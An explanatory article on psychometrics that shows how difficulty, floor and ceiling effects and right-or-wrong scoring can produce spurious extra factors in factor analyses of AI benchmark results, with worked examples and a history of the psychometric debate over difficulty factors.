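# Difficulty factors and floor and ceiling effects mistaken for new abilities in factor analyses of AI benchmarks

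## What does a factor analysis of AI test results claim to find?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that psychologists developed to infer how many underlying traits, or factors, a set of tests measures. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general ability. Since 2023 researchers have also applied the method to AI models. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) as a test, and they ask whether the many benchmarks measure many abilities or only a few. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, or when scores crowd near zero or the maximum, a single ability can produce several factors, and the extra ones reflect only how hard the tests are. Specialists in mental measurement call these extra factors difficulty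 factors.

### The table of results

A factor analysis of AI test results starts with a table. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table a response matrix. Each row is an AI system, each column is an item (a single question or task), and each cell holds the system's result on that item, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The chapter lists 48 models by 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In the software test, a system is a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it act, so the results depend on both.

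Such tables have few rows, or models, compared with those in human testing. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, simulated opinion surveys with 2,000 respondents and at most ten questions. A table of MMLU-Pro results has the opposite shape, with few models and many questions.

Many analysts average each benchmark's items first and work with one column per benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, kept twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. On that leaderboard, 96 model configurations (one model under one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve, which gives a table small enough to follow through every step. A battery is the whole set of items or benchmarks that the same models take, and a probe is an item or benchmark that someone adds to an existing battery.

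### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis works on the correlations between columns. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks' scores rise and fall together in exact proportion across the models, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. In Zhu's table, all 66 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

The common-factor model is a hypothesis about where such correlations come from. Let $x_j$ be a model's score on benchmark $j$, after the analyst has rescaled every column to mean zero and variance one. The hypothesis is that

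$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j .$$

The $f$'s are the factors, a handful of unobserved quantities on which the AI models differ. Each $\lambda$ is a loading, the weight a factor has in a benchmark's score. The last term, $e_j$, is the unique part, which covers everything that affects the score on this benchmark and no other, such as an odd answer format or noise. The factor model treats the factors as causes of the scores, which is why people think they can call a factor an ability.

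If a single factor explains the correlations among benchmarks, the correlation between any two must equal the product of their loadings on that factor. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst can nearly always find loadings that fit three benchmarks, but twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations and only twelve loadings to reproduce them, so the one-factor hypothesis can fail. It fails when some group of benchmarks correlates more strongly within the group than the loadings allow. The analyst then adds a second factor to account for the excess correlation, which is the basis for any claim to have found a second ability.

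Eigenvalues measure how large the surplus is. The 96 models can be plotted as points in a space with twelve axes, one for each benchmark. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the variance of the points along the direction in which they spread most. The second is the largest variance at right angles to that direction, and so on down to the twelfth. Each rescaled benchmark contributes a variance of one, so the eigenvalues add up to twelve. Zhu's first eigenvalue is 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, and the second is 0.91. If all twelve benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79, the first eigenvalue would be 9.69 and the other eleven would be 0.21 each.

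Principal component analysis, a closely related method, uses those directions themselves as its dimensions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that this amounts to the factor model with every $e_j$ set to zero, so all variance counts as shared, even variance specific to a single benchmark. Factor analysis attributes to the factors only the variance that benchmarks have in common. Van der Eijk and Rose complain that applied researchers often confuse the two methods. AI researchers use both, and both raise the question of how many dimensions are real.

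Before interpreting the loadings of two or more factors, analysts choose how to rotate the factors' axes, since every rotation reproduces the correlations equally well. By convention they choose the rotation closest to simple structure, in which each benchmark loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the rest. Varimax rotation, which *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets them correlate. Zhu prefers oblique rotation for benchmark scores because forcing the factors to be uncorrelated would spread a strong general ability across several supposedly independent factors.

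The table below gives the loadings of six of Zhu's twelve benchmarks on three obliquely rotated factors, after Zhu removed the linear trend in release date from each benchmark's scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | paid professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
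| IFBench | following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| CritPt | frontier physics problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | frontier academic knowledge | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

When factors correlate, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed one, as the 1.01 does. Zhu reads Factor 1 as agentic, work-like skill, Factor 2 as academic knowledge and Factor 3 as "physics and hard-reasoning". These names are a person's interpretation of which tests load where, since the computation produces only the loadings. The name of Factor 3 combines a subject with a level of difficulty, and we cannot tell from the loadings alone which of the two explains the factor. Zhu offers all three factors only as an exploration, because the usual rules for choosing the number of factors indicate only one.

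### How many factors to keep

A battery of twelve benchmarks always has twelve eigenvalues, so the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. The oldest common rule, Kaiser's, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds one, because a factor should account for more variance than a single test. This rule is the default in popular software. Methodologists reject it almost unanimously, according to van der Eijk and Rose, partly because eigenvalues grow with the number of items, so a longer battery yields more factors simply because it is longer.

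In Raymond Cattell's scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the bend where the curve flattens out, and keeps the factors to the left of it. The test performs well in simulations, but two people can see the bend in different places.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a simulated one. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the corresponding random eigenvalues or, under a stricter rule, their 95th percentile. This matters for AI data because small tables are noisy. In a table of pure noise with 96 rows and twelve columns, the 95th percentile is 1.79 for the largest eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second largest. Zhu's first eigenvalue, 9.53,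 is well above its threshold and the second, 0.91, is well below, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

Kaiser's rule and the scree plot agree with it on that table, although a statistical criterion that rewards closeness of fit selected four factors. These methods can disagree on other data. In *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank*, a study of human volunteers, Kaiser's rule gave two factors, while parallel analysis gave two with principal components and three with factor analysis. Analysts also interpret dimensions that their own rule would discard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzes five benchmarks and 19 models. Only the first eigenvalue exceeds one, but the paper also describes a second component, with 7% of the variance, as a contrast between execution and reasoning.

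Some textbooks add that a factor should make sense. Van der Eijk and Rose put little trust in this criterion, since researchers can make sense of almost anything. They cite Budaev, who extracted factors from random, uncorrelated variables and found he could easily interpret them using his field's literature.

Parallel analysis guards only against factors that arise by chance, because it compares the real data with random tables whose columns are unrelated. If something other than a second ability makes a group of tests correlate more strongly than one ability would explain, and does so in every sample, the resulting factor's eigenvalue can exceed the threshold just as a real ability's would.

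### Straight lines, difficulty, floor and ceiling

The most likely cause is the factor model's assumption of linearity. Flora, LaBrish and Chalmers (2012) recount in *Old and New Ideas for Data Screening and Assumption Testing* that psychologists built factor analysis to explain continuous test scores, and so wrote it as a linear regression. Each additional unit of the latent ability therefore raises the expected score by the same amount for the weakest AI model as for the strongest. This can't hold at every level of ability if the score has a minimum and a maximum. Kearns therefore replaces the line with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for weak and strong models and steep in between, and cites earlier work by Owen in which straight lines predicted benchmark performance poorly.

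Where a group of models sits on such a curve depends on the difficulty of the test. Difficulty here means the pass rate in a given population, which is the share of models that pass an item or, for a whole benchmark, their average score. A low pass rate means a hard item. The pass rate depends on both the items and the models tested. For example, 5% of one year's models may pass an item that 95% of models pass two years later.

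The floor is the lowest attainable score and the ceiling is the highest. Near either one, models of quite different ability get almost the same score. A right-or-wrong item with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the models pass and about 0.01 when 1% or 99% pass. If every model passes, the variance is zero, so the item's correlation with anything else is undefined.

Guessing raises the effective floor of a multiple-choice test. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks. In the version Kearns analysed, the number of answer options ranges from 2 to 19, so blind guessing scores about 50% on some tasks and about 5% on another.

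Test designers sometimes remove very easy or very hard items before they look for factors. In *A lexical decision task for rapid estimation of crystalized vocabulary knowledge*, a study of Thai vocabulary, the researchers dropped 31 items that more than 97.5% of their 662 participants had answered correctly, reasoning that items with so little variance do not suit factor analysis. Scores on AI benchmarks also move towards the maximum as models improve. Zhu cites a survey by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, meaning that scores were bunched so near the top that they no longer separated the leading models.

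### A factor that reflects the scale of the scores

The correlation between two tests depends on what they measure and on where their scores lie between floor and ceiling. Two hard items tend to correlate more strongly with each other than either does with an easy one, even when all of them draw on the same ability, because right-or-wrong scoring restricts the correlation. The linear model has no term for this effect, so the surplus correlation appears as an extra factor. Hard items then load on one factor and easy items on another, and an analyst who sees only the loadings may take them for two abilities. Bond's Logical Operations Test is a small example. It has 35 right-or-wrong items that psychometricians assume measure one thing, and the average pass rate was 0.75 in a sample of 150 people. In *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, an eigenvalue-based method for choosing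 the number of factors suggested three from ordinary correlations and one from correlations meant for categorical answers.

Researchers are most likely to mistake a statistical artifact for a new ability when they add tests to an established battery. Existing benchmarks usually yield one dominant factor. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks and retained a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The paper sensibly responded by proposing new tests of distinct, more basic abilities. If such tests are added to the battery and load on a factor of their own, researchers may be tempted to announce a new dimension of machine ability.

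But new probes often differ from the old battery in difficulty as well as content, because builders want tests that current models have not mastered. Some builders select tasks for this reason. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater at the time of selection. When most models score near zero on the probes and near the maximum on much of the old battery, a new ability would produce a separate factor, but so could a single ability if scores flatten near the minimum and maximum. The difference matters because organisations consult leaderboards when they buy models, and regulators consult them when they decide what to examine. A separate leaderboard column would be justified if the factor reflected a new ability, but not if it reflected only the difficulty of the probes.

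## How can one ability produce several factors when answers are right or wrong?

A single ability can produce several factors because right-or-wrong scoring limits how strongly an easy item can correlate with a hard one. The two items' pass rates determine this limit exactly.

### The limit on the correlation between two items

When two variables take only the values 0 and 1, statisticians call their ordinary Pearson correlation the phi coefficient. Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, writes it in terms of four counts. Let $a$ be the number of models that fail both items and $d$ the number that pass both, and let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers that pass only the one or only the other. Then

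$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} .$$

Phi reaches 1 only if $b$ and $c$ are both zero, which means that the same models pass both items. The two items must therefore have equal pass rates. If 90% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, at least 40% of models pass the first and fail the second, so the correlation is below 1 even if both items test the same thing.

The size of the shortfall follows from the pass rates. Call the harder item's pass rate $p_1$ and the easier item's $p_2$, and let $p_{12}$ be the share of models that pass both. In these terms

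$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} .$$

Once the pass rates are known, $p_{12}$ is the only quantity still free to vary. It can't exceed $p_1$, since a model that passes both items has passed the harder one. It equals $p_1$ when no model passes the harder item and fails the easier one, which is the condition that Wilkins (1962), in *Factor Analysis and Multiple Scalogram Analysis*, gives for the largest possible phi. Putting $p_1$ in place of $p_{12}$ makes the numerator $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the limit becomes

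$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}} .$$

The expression under the root is the odds of passing the harder item divided by the odds of passing the easier one. A pass rate of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, 0.5 means even odds, and 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Items with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9 can therefore correlate at no more than $\sqrt{1/9}$, or 0.33. Items with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 can correlate at no more than 0.11, even though they would correlate at −1 if the models that passed the hard item were exactly those that failed the easy one.

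In some sets of items, any test-taker who passes an item also passes all the easier ones, so every pair is at its limit. Psychometricians call such a set a perfect scale, or a Guttman scale after Louis Guttman, who worked out its theory. Dividing each phi by its limit looks like an easy fix, since it makes every value on a perfect scale equal 1. Horst (1972), in *Metricized Smallest Space Analysis*, uses this division to reduce a perfect scale to a single dimension. Warrens (2008), in *On Association Coefficients for 2×2 Tables*, shows that this kind of rescaling turns phi, Cohen's kappa and a family of related measures into the same coefficient, Loevinger's H.

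Rescaling causes trouble when the items don't form a perfect scale. Wilkins repeats an example of Guttman's in which 100 people answer three yes-or-no questions. Everyone who says yes to the second question also says yes to the first and third, so the second question's correlation with each of the others is at its upper limit and is rescaled to +1. But everyone says yes to at least one of the first and third questions, so the correlation between those two is at its lower limit and is rescaled to −1. No ordinary scores could correlate like this, since two variables that each correlate +1 with a third must also correlate +1 with each other. A table of such values can have negative eigenvalues, which make no sense as variances. Wilkins therefore kept to plain phi, even though it is still subject to the limit.

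### Ten models on one scale

An invented table shows how the limit affects a factor analysis. In it, ten models that lie on one perfect scale take nine items, of which three are easy, three are medium and three are hard.

| Number of models | Three easy items | Three medium items | Three hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail |
| 4 | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail |
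| 1 | pass | pass | pass |

The pass rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There is no guessing or noise, and the number of items a model passes determines which of the nine it passes, so one factor ought to be enough to describe the results.

Items of the same difficulty have identical columns, so they correlate at 1. The correlation is 0.33 between an easy and a medium item, 0.33 between a medium and a hard item, and 0.11 between an easy and a hard item. A single factor can't reproduce these correlations. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so two easy items that correlate at 1 must both have loadings of 1, and so must two hard items. An easy and a hard item would then also have to correlate at 1, rather than 0.11.

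The correlation matrix's three nonzero eigenvalues are 4.59, 2.67 and 1.74, which account for 51%, 30% and 19% of the variance. All three exceed one, so Kaiser's rule gives three factors even though a single noiseless ability produced the data.

Parallel analysis does not prevent this mistake. Ten rows are too few for the comparison with random data to be informative, but copying each model a hundred times gives a table of 1,000 rows with the same correlations. Random data with 1,000 rows and nine columns has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.2, and all three eigenvalues from the copied table pass the comparison.

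On a perfect scale, each new level of difficulty adds one dimension, which is why three levels gave three factors. Horst states as a general rule that a table of right-or-wrong answers has at least as many dimensions as distinct pass rates, but this is too strong. Wilkins had pointed out an exception ten years earlier. If the test-takers fall into a few groups and everyone in a group gives the same answers, the number of groups limits the number of factors, however many pass rates there are.

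Longer scales make the count worse. Wilkins factored perfect scales on which every total score was equally common. With $n$ items, each at its own level of difficulty, he found that the $k$-th eigenvalue is

$$\frac{n+1}{k(k+1)} .$$

For six items, the eigenvalues are 3.50, 1.17, 0.58 and so on, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above one, keeps two. For a hundred items, the same formula gives nine eigenvalues above one. The first factor explains little more than half the variance on a long scale of this kind, and the second always explains a third as much as the first.

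### The arch pattern

The loadings of the nine items, before any rotation, show what the extra factors consist of.

| Items | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.57 |
| Hard | 0.65 | −0.67 | 0.36 |

All items load positively on Factor 1, which ranks the models correctly. Factor 2 contrasts the easy items with the hard ones, so a model's Factor 2 score depends on its result on an easy item minus its result on a hard item, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Since 90% of models pass an easy item, passing it puts a model 0.33 above the average and failing it puts a model 3 below. Passing a hard item puts a model 3 above the average and failing it puts a model 0.33 below. From the weakest model to the strongest, the easy-minus-hard differences are −2.67, 0.67, 0.67 and −2.67.

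The weakest and strongest models get the same low score on Factor 2, the weakest because it failed the easy items and the strongest because it passed the hard ones. If Factor 2 were an ability, a model that fails every item would be exactly as good at it as a model that passes every item.

This is called the arch pattern because the points form an arch when we plot Factor 2 against Factor 1. In the example, the arch is an exact parabola. If both factors have a variance of one, a model that scores $s$ on Factor 1 scores $0.70\,(1 - s^2)$ on Factor 2. The two factors are uncorrelated because the rising half of the arch cancels the falling half, but Factor 2 adds no information about a model because its Factor 1 score fully determines its Factor 2 score.

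Scores on factor 3 rise, fall and rise again as ability increases (−1.07, 0.98, −0.98 and 1.07). Wilkins plotted the same family of curves for longer scales, where each curve has one more bend than the last. Guttman had also found these curves and gave them psychological meanings. In attitude data, he interpreted the second component as the intensity of an attitude, the third as "closure" and the fourth as "involution". Wilkins got the curves from answers he had made up, and he followed the psychometrician Warren Torgerson in concluding that these names have no meaning for such data.

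An analyst who looked at Factor 2 in this form might well become suspicious. Rotation removes the clue. If the analyst keeps two factors and turns the axes by 45 degrees, which is what varimax does here, the loadings become:

| Items | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Medium | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Hard | −0.01 | 0.93 |

An "easy" factor and a "hard" factor have replaced the general factor and the arch. The easy and hard items show nearly perfect simple structure, which analysts usually take as a sign that they have found the right factors. Wilkins found the same pattern in a seven-item perfect scale. Apart from a minus sign shared by all the loadings, the loadings on one factor are 0.00, 0.18, 0.40, 0.62, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.82 from one end of the scale to the other, and the loadings on the second factor are the same numbers in reverse order. If the analyst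 of the ten models keeps all three factors, some rotation gives each level of difficulty its own factor, with loadings above 0.97.

The correlations alone can't rule out the possibility that several abilities produced them. In the example, the correlation between easy and hard items, 1/9, is the product of the other two, 1/3 and 1/3. Guttman studied tables with this property and explained them by growing complexity, where each test in the sequence requires every ability the previous test needed and one more. Three real abilities arranged in that way would fit the table as well as one ability does. McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, points out that the two explanations imply different patterns of scores. Separate, independent abilities would scatter the models across the plot, while a single ability confines them to a curve.

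### Items with noise

AI models sometimes pass a hard item and fail an easier one, so the perfect scale is an extreme case. The same effect still appears when the items are noisy, but it is weaker, and a standard model of test answers gives its size.

Suppose a model's ability $x$ is normally distributed across models, with mean zero and variance one. The model's hidden performance on item $i$ is $L_i x$ plus normally distributed noise, which is independent across items and scaled so that performance has a variance of one. The model passes if its performance exceeds a threshold $h_i$. Half the models pass an item with a threshold of zero, 10% pass at 1.28, and 90% pass at −1.28. The item curve, which gives the probability of passing at each level of ability, is S-shaped.

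The hidden performances on items $i$ and $j$ correlate at $r = L_i L_j$. This is the product rule for a single factor, so the one-factor hypothesis holds exactly before anyone marks the answers right or wrong. After marking, the covariance of the two items is

$$f(h_i)\,f(h_j)\left[\, r + \frac{r^2}{2}\,h_i h_j + \frac{r^3}{6}\,(h_i^2-1)(h_j^2-1) + \dots \right],$$

where $f$ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve at the threshold. It is small for very easy and very hard items, because few performances fall near their thresholds. Dividing the covariance by the two items' standard deviations gives phi.

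Multiplying the first term in the brackets by the densities gives the product of $L_i f(h_i)$ and $L_j f(h_j)$. This is the form of a single factor with one loading for each item, so if the series had only this term, a factor analysis would find one ability.

The second term is also a product of one part for each item, $L_i^2 h_i f(h_i)/\sqrt{2}$ and its counterpart for item $j$, so it has the form of a second factor. Its loadings take the sign of the threshold, which is negative for easy items, zero for items that half the models pass, and positive for hard ones. The term is therefore positive for two hard items or two easy items, and negative for a hard item paired with an easy one. As a result, items within each group correlate more than a single factor allows, and items from different groups correlate less. A linear factor analysis can only account for this by adding a factor.

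The third term's loadings depend on $h^2 - 1$, so it separates items of extreme difficulty from items of moderate difficulty, as Factor 3 did for the ten models. The series is infinite, and each further term behaves like another, usually weaker, factor.

McDonald arrived at the same coefficients from the item curve, and his route shows where the second factor comes from. He wrote the curve as a sum of polynomials in ability:

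$$P(\text{pass} \mid x) = p_i + L_i f(h_i)\,x + \frac{L_i^2\,h_i f(h_i)}{2}\,(x^2 - 1) + \dots$$

The first part is the pass rate, the second is the best straight line through the curve, and the third is the curve's bend. A hard item's curve bends upwards because it stays flat among weak models and climbs among strong ones. An easy item's curve bends downwards because it climbs among weak models and then levels off. A linear factor model can represent only the straight line, so the bends, which vary systematically from item to item, appear as a second factor on which a model's score is proportional to $x^2 - 1$. This is the same arch as before, turned upside down because the hard items now have the positive sign.

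The ratio of the second term to the first, $r h_i h_j / 2$, shows when the artefact matters. For two items that 10% of models pass, with $r$ at 0.64, the ratio is 0.53, so the second term increases the covariance by about half. If 10% pass one item and 90% pass the other, the second term reduces the covariance by the same amount. With pass rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the ratio is only 0.09 in size.

The next table shows the effect on batteries with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items that all measure one ability. The values are for a very large population of models, so sampling error does not contribute to the second eigenvalue.

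| Pass rates | $r$ | Phi, two hard items | Phi, hard with easy | Second eigenvalue, 9 items | Second eigenvalue, 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 8.89 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 1.38 | 3.10 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.45 |

Noise and a narrower range of difficulty both shrink the second factor. In the first three rows, the more faithfully the items measure the one ability, the larger $r$ is and the stronger the apparent evidence for a second ability that doesn't exist. Adding items also raises the spurious eigenvalue, even in cases where it is below one with nine items.

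In a factor analysis of correlations, an item's loading from the second term of the series is largest at a pass rate of about 5% or 95%. At more extreme pass rates the loading shrinks, because hardly any performances fall near the threshold and the item correlates weakly with everything. The later terms also become more important at these rates, so one extra factor may not account for all the curvature.

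When items are weak and their difficulty varies only modestly, an analyst may never see a difficulty factor. Wilkins factored phi coefficients from real data on soldiers' attitudes to officers, votes in the United Nations General Assembly and answers to a decision-making questionnaire, and found no difficulty factor in any of them. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about officers came from scales that Guttman had judged close to perfect.

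### McDonald's polynomial factor model

McDonald built the bends into the factor model itself. In his version for a single ability, a test-taker's standardised score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = b_{i1}\,h_1(x) + b_{i2}\,h_2(x) + \dots + b_{ir}\,h_r(x) + u_i e_i .$$

There is only one latent ability, $x$. The functions $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are polynomials in $x$ of increasing degree, chosen to be uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. (They are unrelated to the thresholds above, which are also written with an $h$.) $h_1$ is $x$ itself, and if ability is normally distributed, $h_2$ is $(x^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each $b$ is a loading, and $u_i e_i$ is the unique part.

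Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, this model implies that two tests correlate at

$$b_{i1}b_{j1} + b_{i2}b_{j2} + \dots + b_{ir}b_{jr},$$

which is the formula for an ordinary factor model with $r$ separate, uncorrelated abilities. The ordinary model requires its factors to be uncorrelated but says nothing about whether one is a curved function of another. Any correlation matrix that fits one ability with curves of degree $r$ therefore fits $r$ abilities with straight lines equally well, and no rule based on eigenvalues can choose between them.

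McDonald chooses between them using the test-takers' scores. He extracts factors in the usual way, computes each person's score on every factor, and estimates how much of the scatter comes from the unique parts. He then rotates the factors until the second score is as close as possible to a quadratic function of the first, and tests whether this relation is stronger than chance would produce.

McDonald tried this on Raven's Progressive Matrices, which ask people to choose the missing piece of a pattern. He grouped the 48 items of the 1947 version into twelve subtests of four. Among 390 schoolboys in Sydney, the average score on a subtest ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 out of 4. Three eigenvalues exceeded one. McDonald set the third factor aside because its scores fell into three clumps, and plotted scores on the second factor against scores on the first. The points gathered around a parabola, which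 he estimated as $0.6\,(x^2 + 0.16x - 1)$. The test statistic for the curve was 112.8, compared with the roughly 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. Loadings on the second factor correlated at −0.715 with the subtests' average scores, so easier subtests tended to have lower loadings, as the series predicts.

For the boys, then, the factor that looked like a second ability mostly reflected the curvature of the first. McDonald did not claim that this always happens. He wrote that easy and hard tasks may really differ in kind, and that a relation between loadings and difficulty can't rule this out. Showing that one ability is enough requires the curve in the scores.

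McDonald's second sample, 93 psychology students, gave a less clear result. The plot showed no obvious parabola, but he found a statistically significant one after turning the axes by about 25 degrees, on what he called a "rather imaginative hunch". The test is somewhat biased toward his hypothesis, since he had picked the starting rotation by looking for a parabola in the same data. The loadings had no significant correlation with difficulty before or after rotation. Eleven of the twelve curves bent the same way, as the curves of easy tests do, even though the students averaged less than half marks on three of the subtests. The bends therefore did not separate the easy subtests from the hard ones. If the curve is real, an analyst who checked only whether the loadings followed difficulty would have mistaken this factor for a separate ability.

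## What did psychometricians conclude about difficulty factors?

Psychometricians have given three explanations of difficulty factors. Guilford thought they might be real abilities, Wherry and Gaylord attributed them to the correlation coefficient, and McDonald attributed them to the factor model's assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability. Hattie's *Methodology Review*, a survey of ways to check whether a test measures one thing, traces the problem to Spearman in 1927. The main dispute began in 1941 with a hearing test.

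### Guilford's three pitch abilities

In the Seashore test of pitch discrimination, people hear two tones and judge whether the second is higher or lower than the first. Items get harder as the difference in frequency gets smaller. J. P. Guilford factored ten subtests, with differences from 30 cycles per second down to 0.5. He found three factors, although one had seemed likely because the subtests differed only in the size of the frequency difference.

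Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, quotes Guilford's summary of the three factors. One accounted for most of the variance, and its loadings fell steadily as the subtests got harder. Another loaded most heavily on hard subtests, especially those with differences of 2 to 5 cycles. The third loaded most heavily on subtests with differences of 5 to 12 cycles. Guilford could not explain the factors, but he accepted the hypothesis that they were distinct abilities. He concluded that the same kind of item may measure different abilities depending on how hard it is for the people who take it.

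Bond doubts that three separate hearing abilities could exist within such a narrow range of frequencies. The pattern also resembles the rotated factors of the ten invented models, where one ability produced an easy, a medium and a hard factor. Guilford's own earlier paper, *The psychophysics of mental test difficulty* (1937), gives another reason for doubt. It found that the easiness of an item on the Seashore tests is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the stimulus. A single smooth law over the whole range would be surprising if different parts of the range required different abilities. It would still be possible, because the law describes how hard items are on average, while factors describe differences between people.

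### The correlation coefficient as the cause

Later in 1941, Ferguson's *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* offered a statistical explanation, although according to Bond it made no direct reference to Guilford. Ferguson described how unequal difficulty limits phi, and he found a similar limit on the correlation between whole tests. He concluded that a battery with more levels of difficulty generally has a correlation matrix of higher rank, so it takes more factors to reproduce the matrix. He suggested that researchers build batteries from tests of roughly equal difficulty to make the factors easier to interpret.

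Ferguson's result was awkward for factor analysts, who had defined a set of items as homogeneous if its correlation matrix has rank one. By that definition, a set of pitch items would not be homogeneous if it included both easy and hard ones. Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, argued that the definition was ambiguous because analysts had not said whether the items should be alike in content, difficulty or both, or which correlation coefficient to use.

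Wherry and Gaylord concluded that the choice of correlation coefficient doesn't matter if the items are alike in content and difficulty, but that if the items share content and differ in difficulty, only the tetrachoric correlation can show that the content is homogeneous. This coefficient estimates the correlation between the hidden performances behind two right-or-wrong items, assuming those performances follow a normal distribution. Two items that measure the same ability without noise have a tetrachoric correlation of 1 whatever their pass rates, whereas their phi coefficient falls as the pass rates diverge.

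Wherry and Gaylord called the extra factors that phi produces "constant error factors", as opposed to content factors. They saw no point in using factor analysis to find them, since difficulty is easier to measure by counting passes. They also considered a range of difficulty desirable and practically unavoidable, which mostly rules out Ferguson's suggestion. A battery of equally hard tests would distinguish well only between test-takers near one level of ability. They therefore recommended tetrachoric correlations for every factor analysis.

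According to Hattie, Guilford had already used tetrachoric correlations on the pitch test. Wherry and Gaylord accepted that if tetrachorics remove the effect of difficulty, a difficulty factor that remains can't be an artefact of phi. They held that such a factor disproves the claim that the items measure one thing. On their reasoning, Guilford's factors were evidence of several abilities. Bond prefers Ferguson's explanation, but it concerns phi and does not by itself account for factors that Guilford found with tetrachorics.

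### Guessing

A listener who is asked which of two tones is higher, and can't tell, still has an even chance of answering correctly. Carroll (1945), in *The effect of difficulty and chance success on correlations between items*, proposed a way to correct the two-by-two table of passes and failures for guessing. Carroll agreed with Wherry and Gaylord that the Pearson correlation tends to shrink as items differ more in difficulty, and that the tetrachoric correlation is the proper coefficient for such items. But according to Hattie, Carroll also showed that guessing makes tetrachorics shrink too as difficulties diverge.

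An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 90% of listeners can hear the large difference in the easy items and 20% can hear the small difference in the hard items. Everyone who hears the small difference also hears the large one, so a single ability determines who hears what. Listeners who can't hear a difference guess correctly half the time, which raises the pass rates to 95% and 60%.

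| Pair of items | Tetrachoric without guessing | Tetrachoric with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy items | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two hard items | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| One easy, one hard | 1.00 | 0.12 |

A single factor would need loadings of about 0.90 on the easy items and 0.51 on the hard ones to reproduce the correlations within each group. Those loadings imply a correlation of 0.46 between an easy and a hard item, but the actual correlation is 0.12. The analyst therefore needs a second factor, even after following Wherry and Gaylord's advice.

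Correcting for chance works well here. If we subtract the chance rate of 0.5 from each pass rate and divide by the remaining 0.5, 95% becomes 90% again and 60% becomes 20%. The same reasoning recovers the full table of who can hear which items. But this works only if people guess blindly, and on many multiple-choice tests they can rule out some of the wrong answers first. Hattie reports that in 1980 the psychometrician Frederic Lord emphatically advised against using tetrachoric correlations where there is guessing.

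The example shows that a difficulty factor in tetrachoric correlations from a two-choice test is not good evidence of a second ability, though it doesn't prove that guessing produced Guilford's factors.

In 1961 Carroll wrote another paper on how to choose a correlation coefficient, and in 1983 he reported work on a pitch discrimination test. *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests* (Carroll, 1990) describes the method he used for the pitch test. He took people with similar total scores and plotted their share of correct answers against item difficulty. He defined an ability by how performance declines over the whole range of difficulty. On this definition, a person's results on easy and hard pitch items are points on one curve, so they don't require a separate ability at each level of difficulty.

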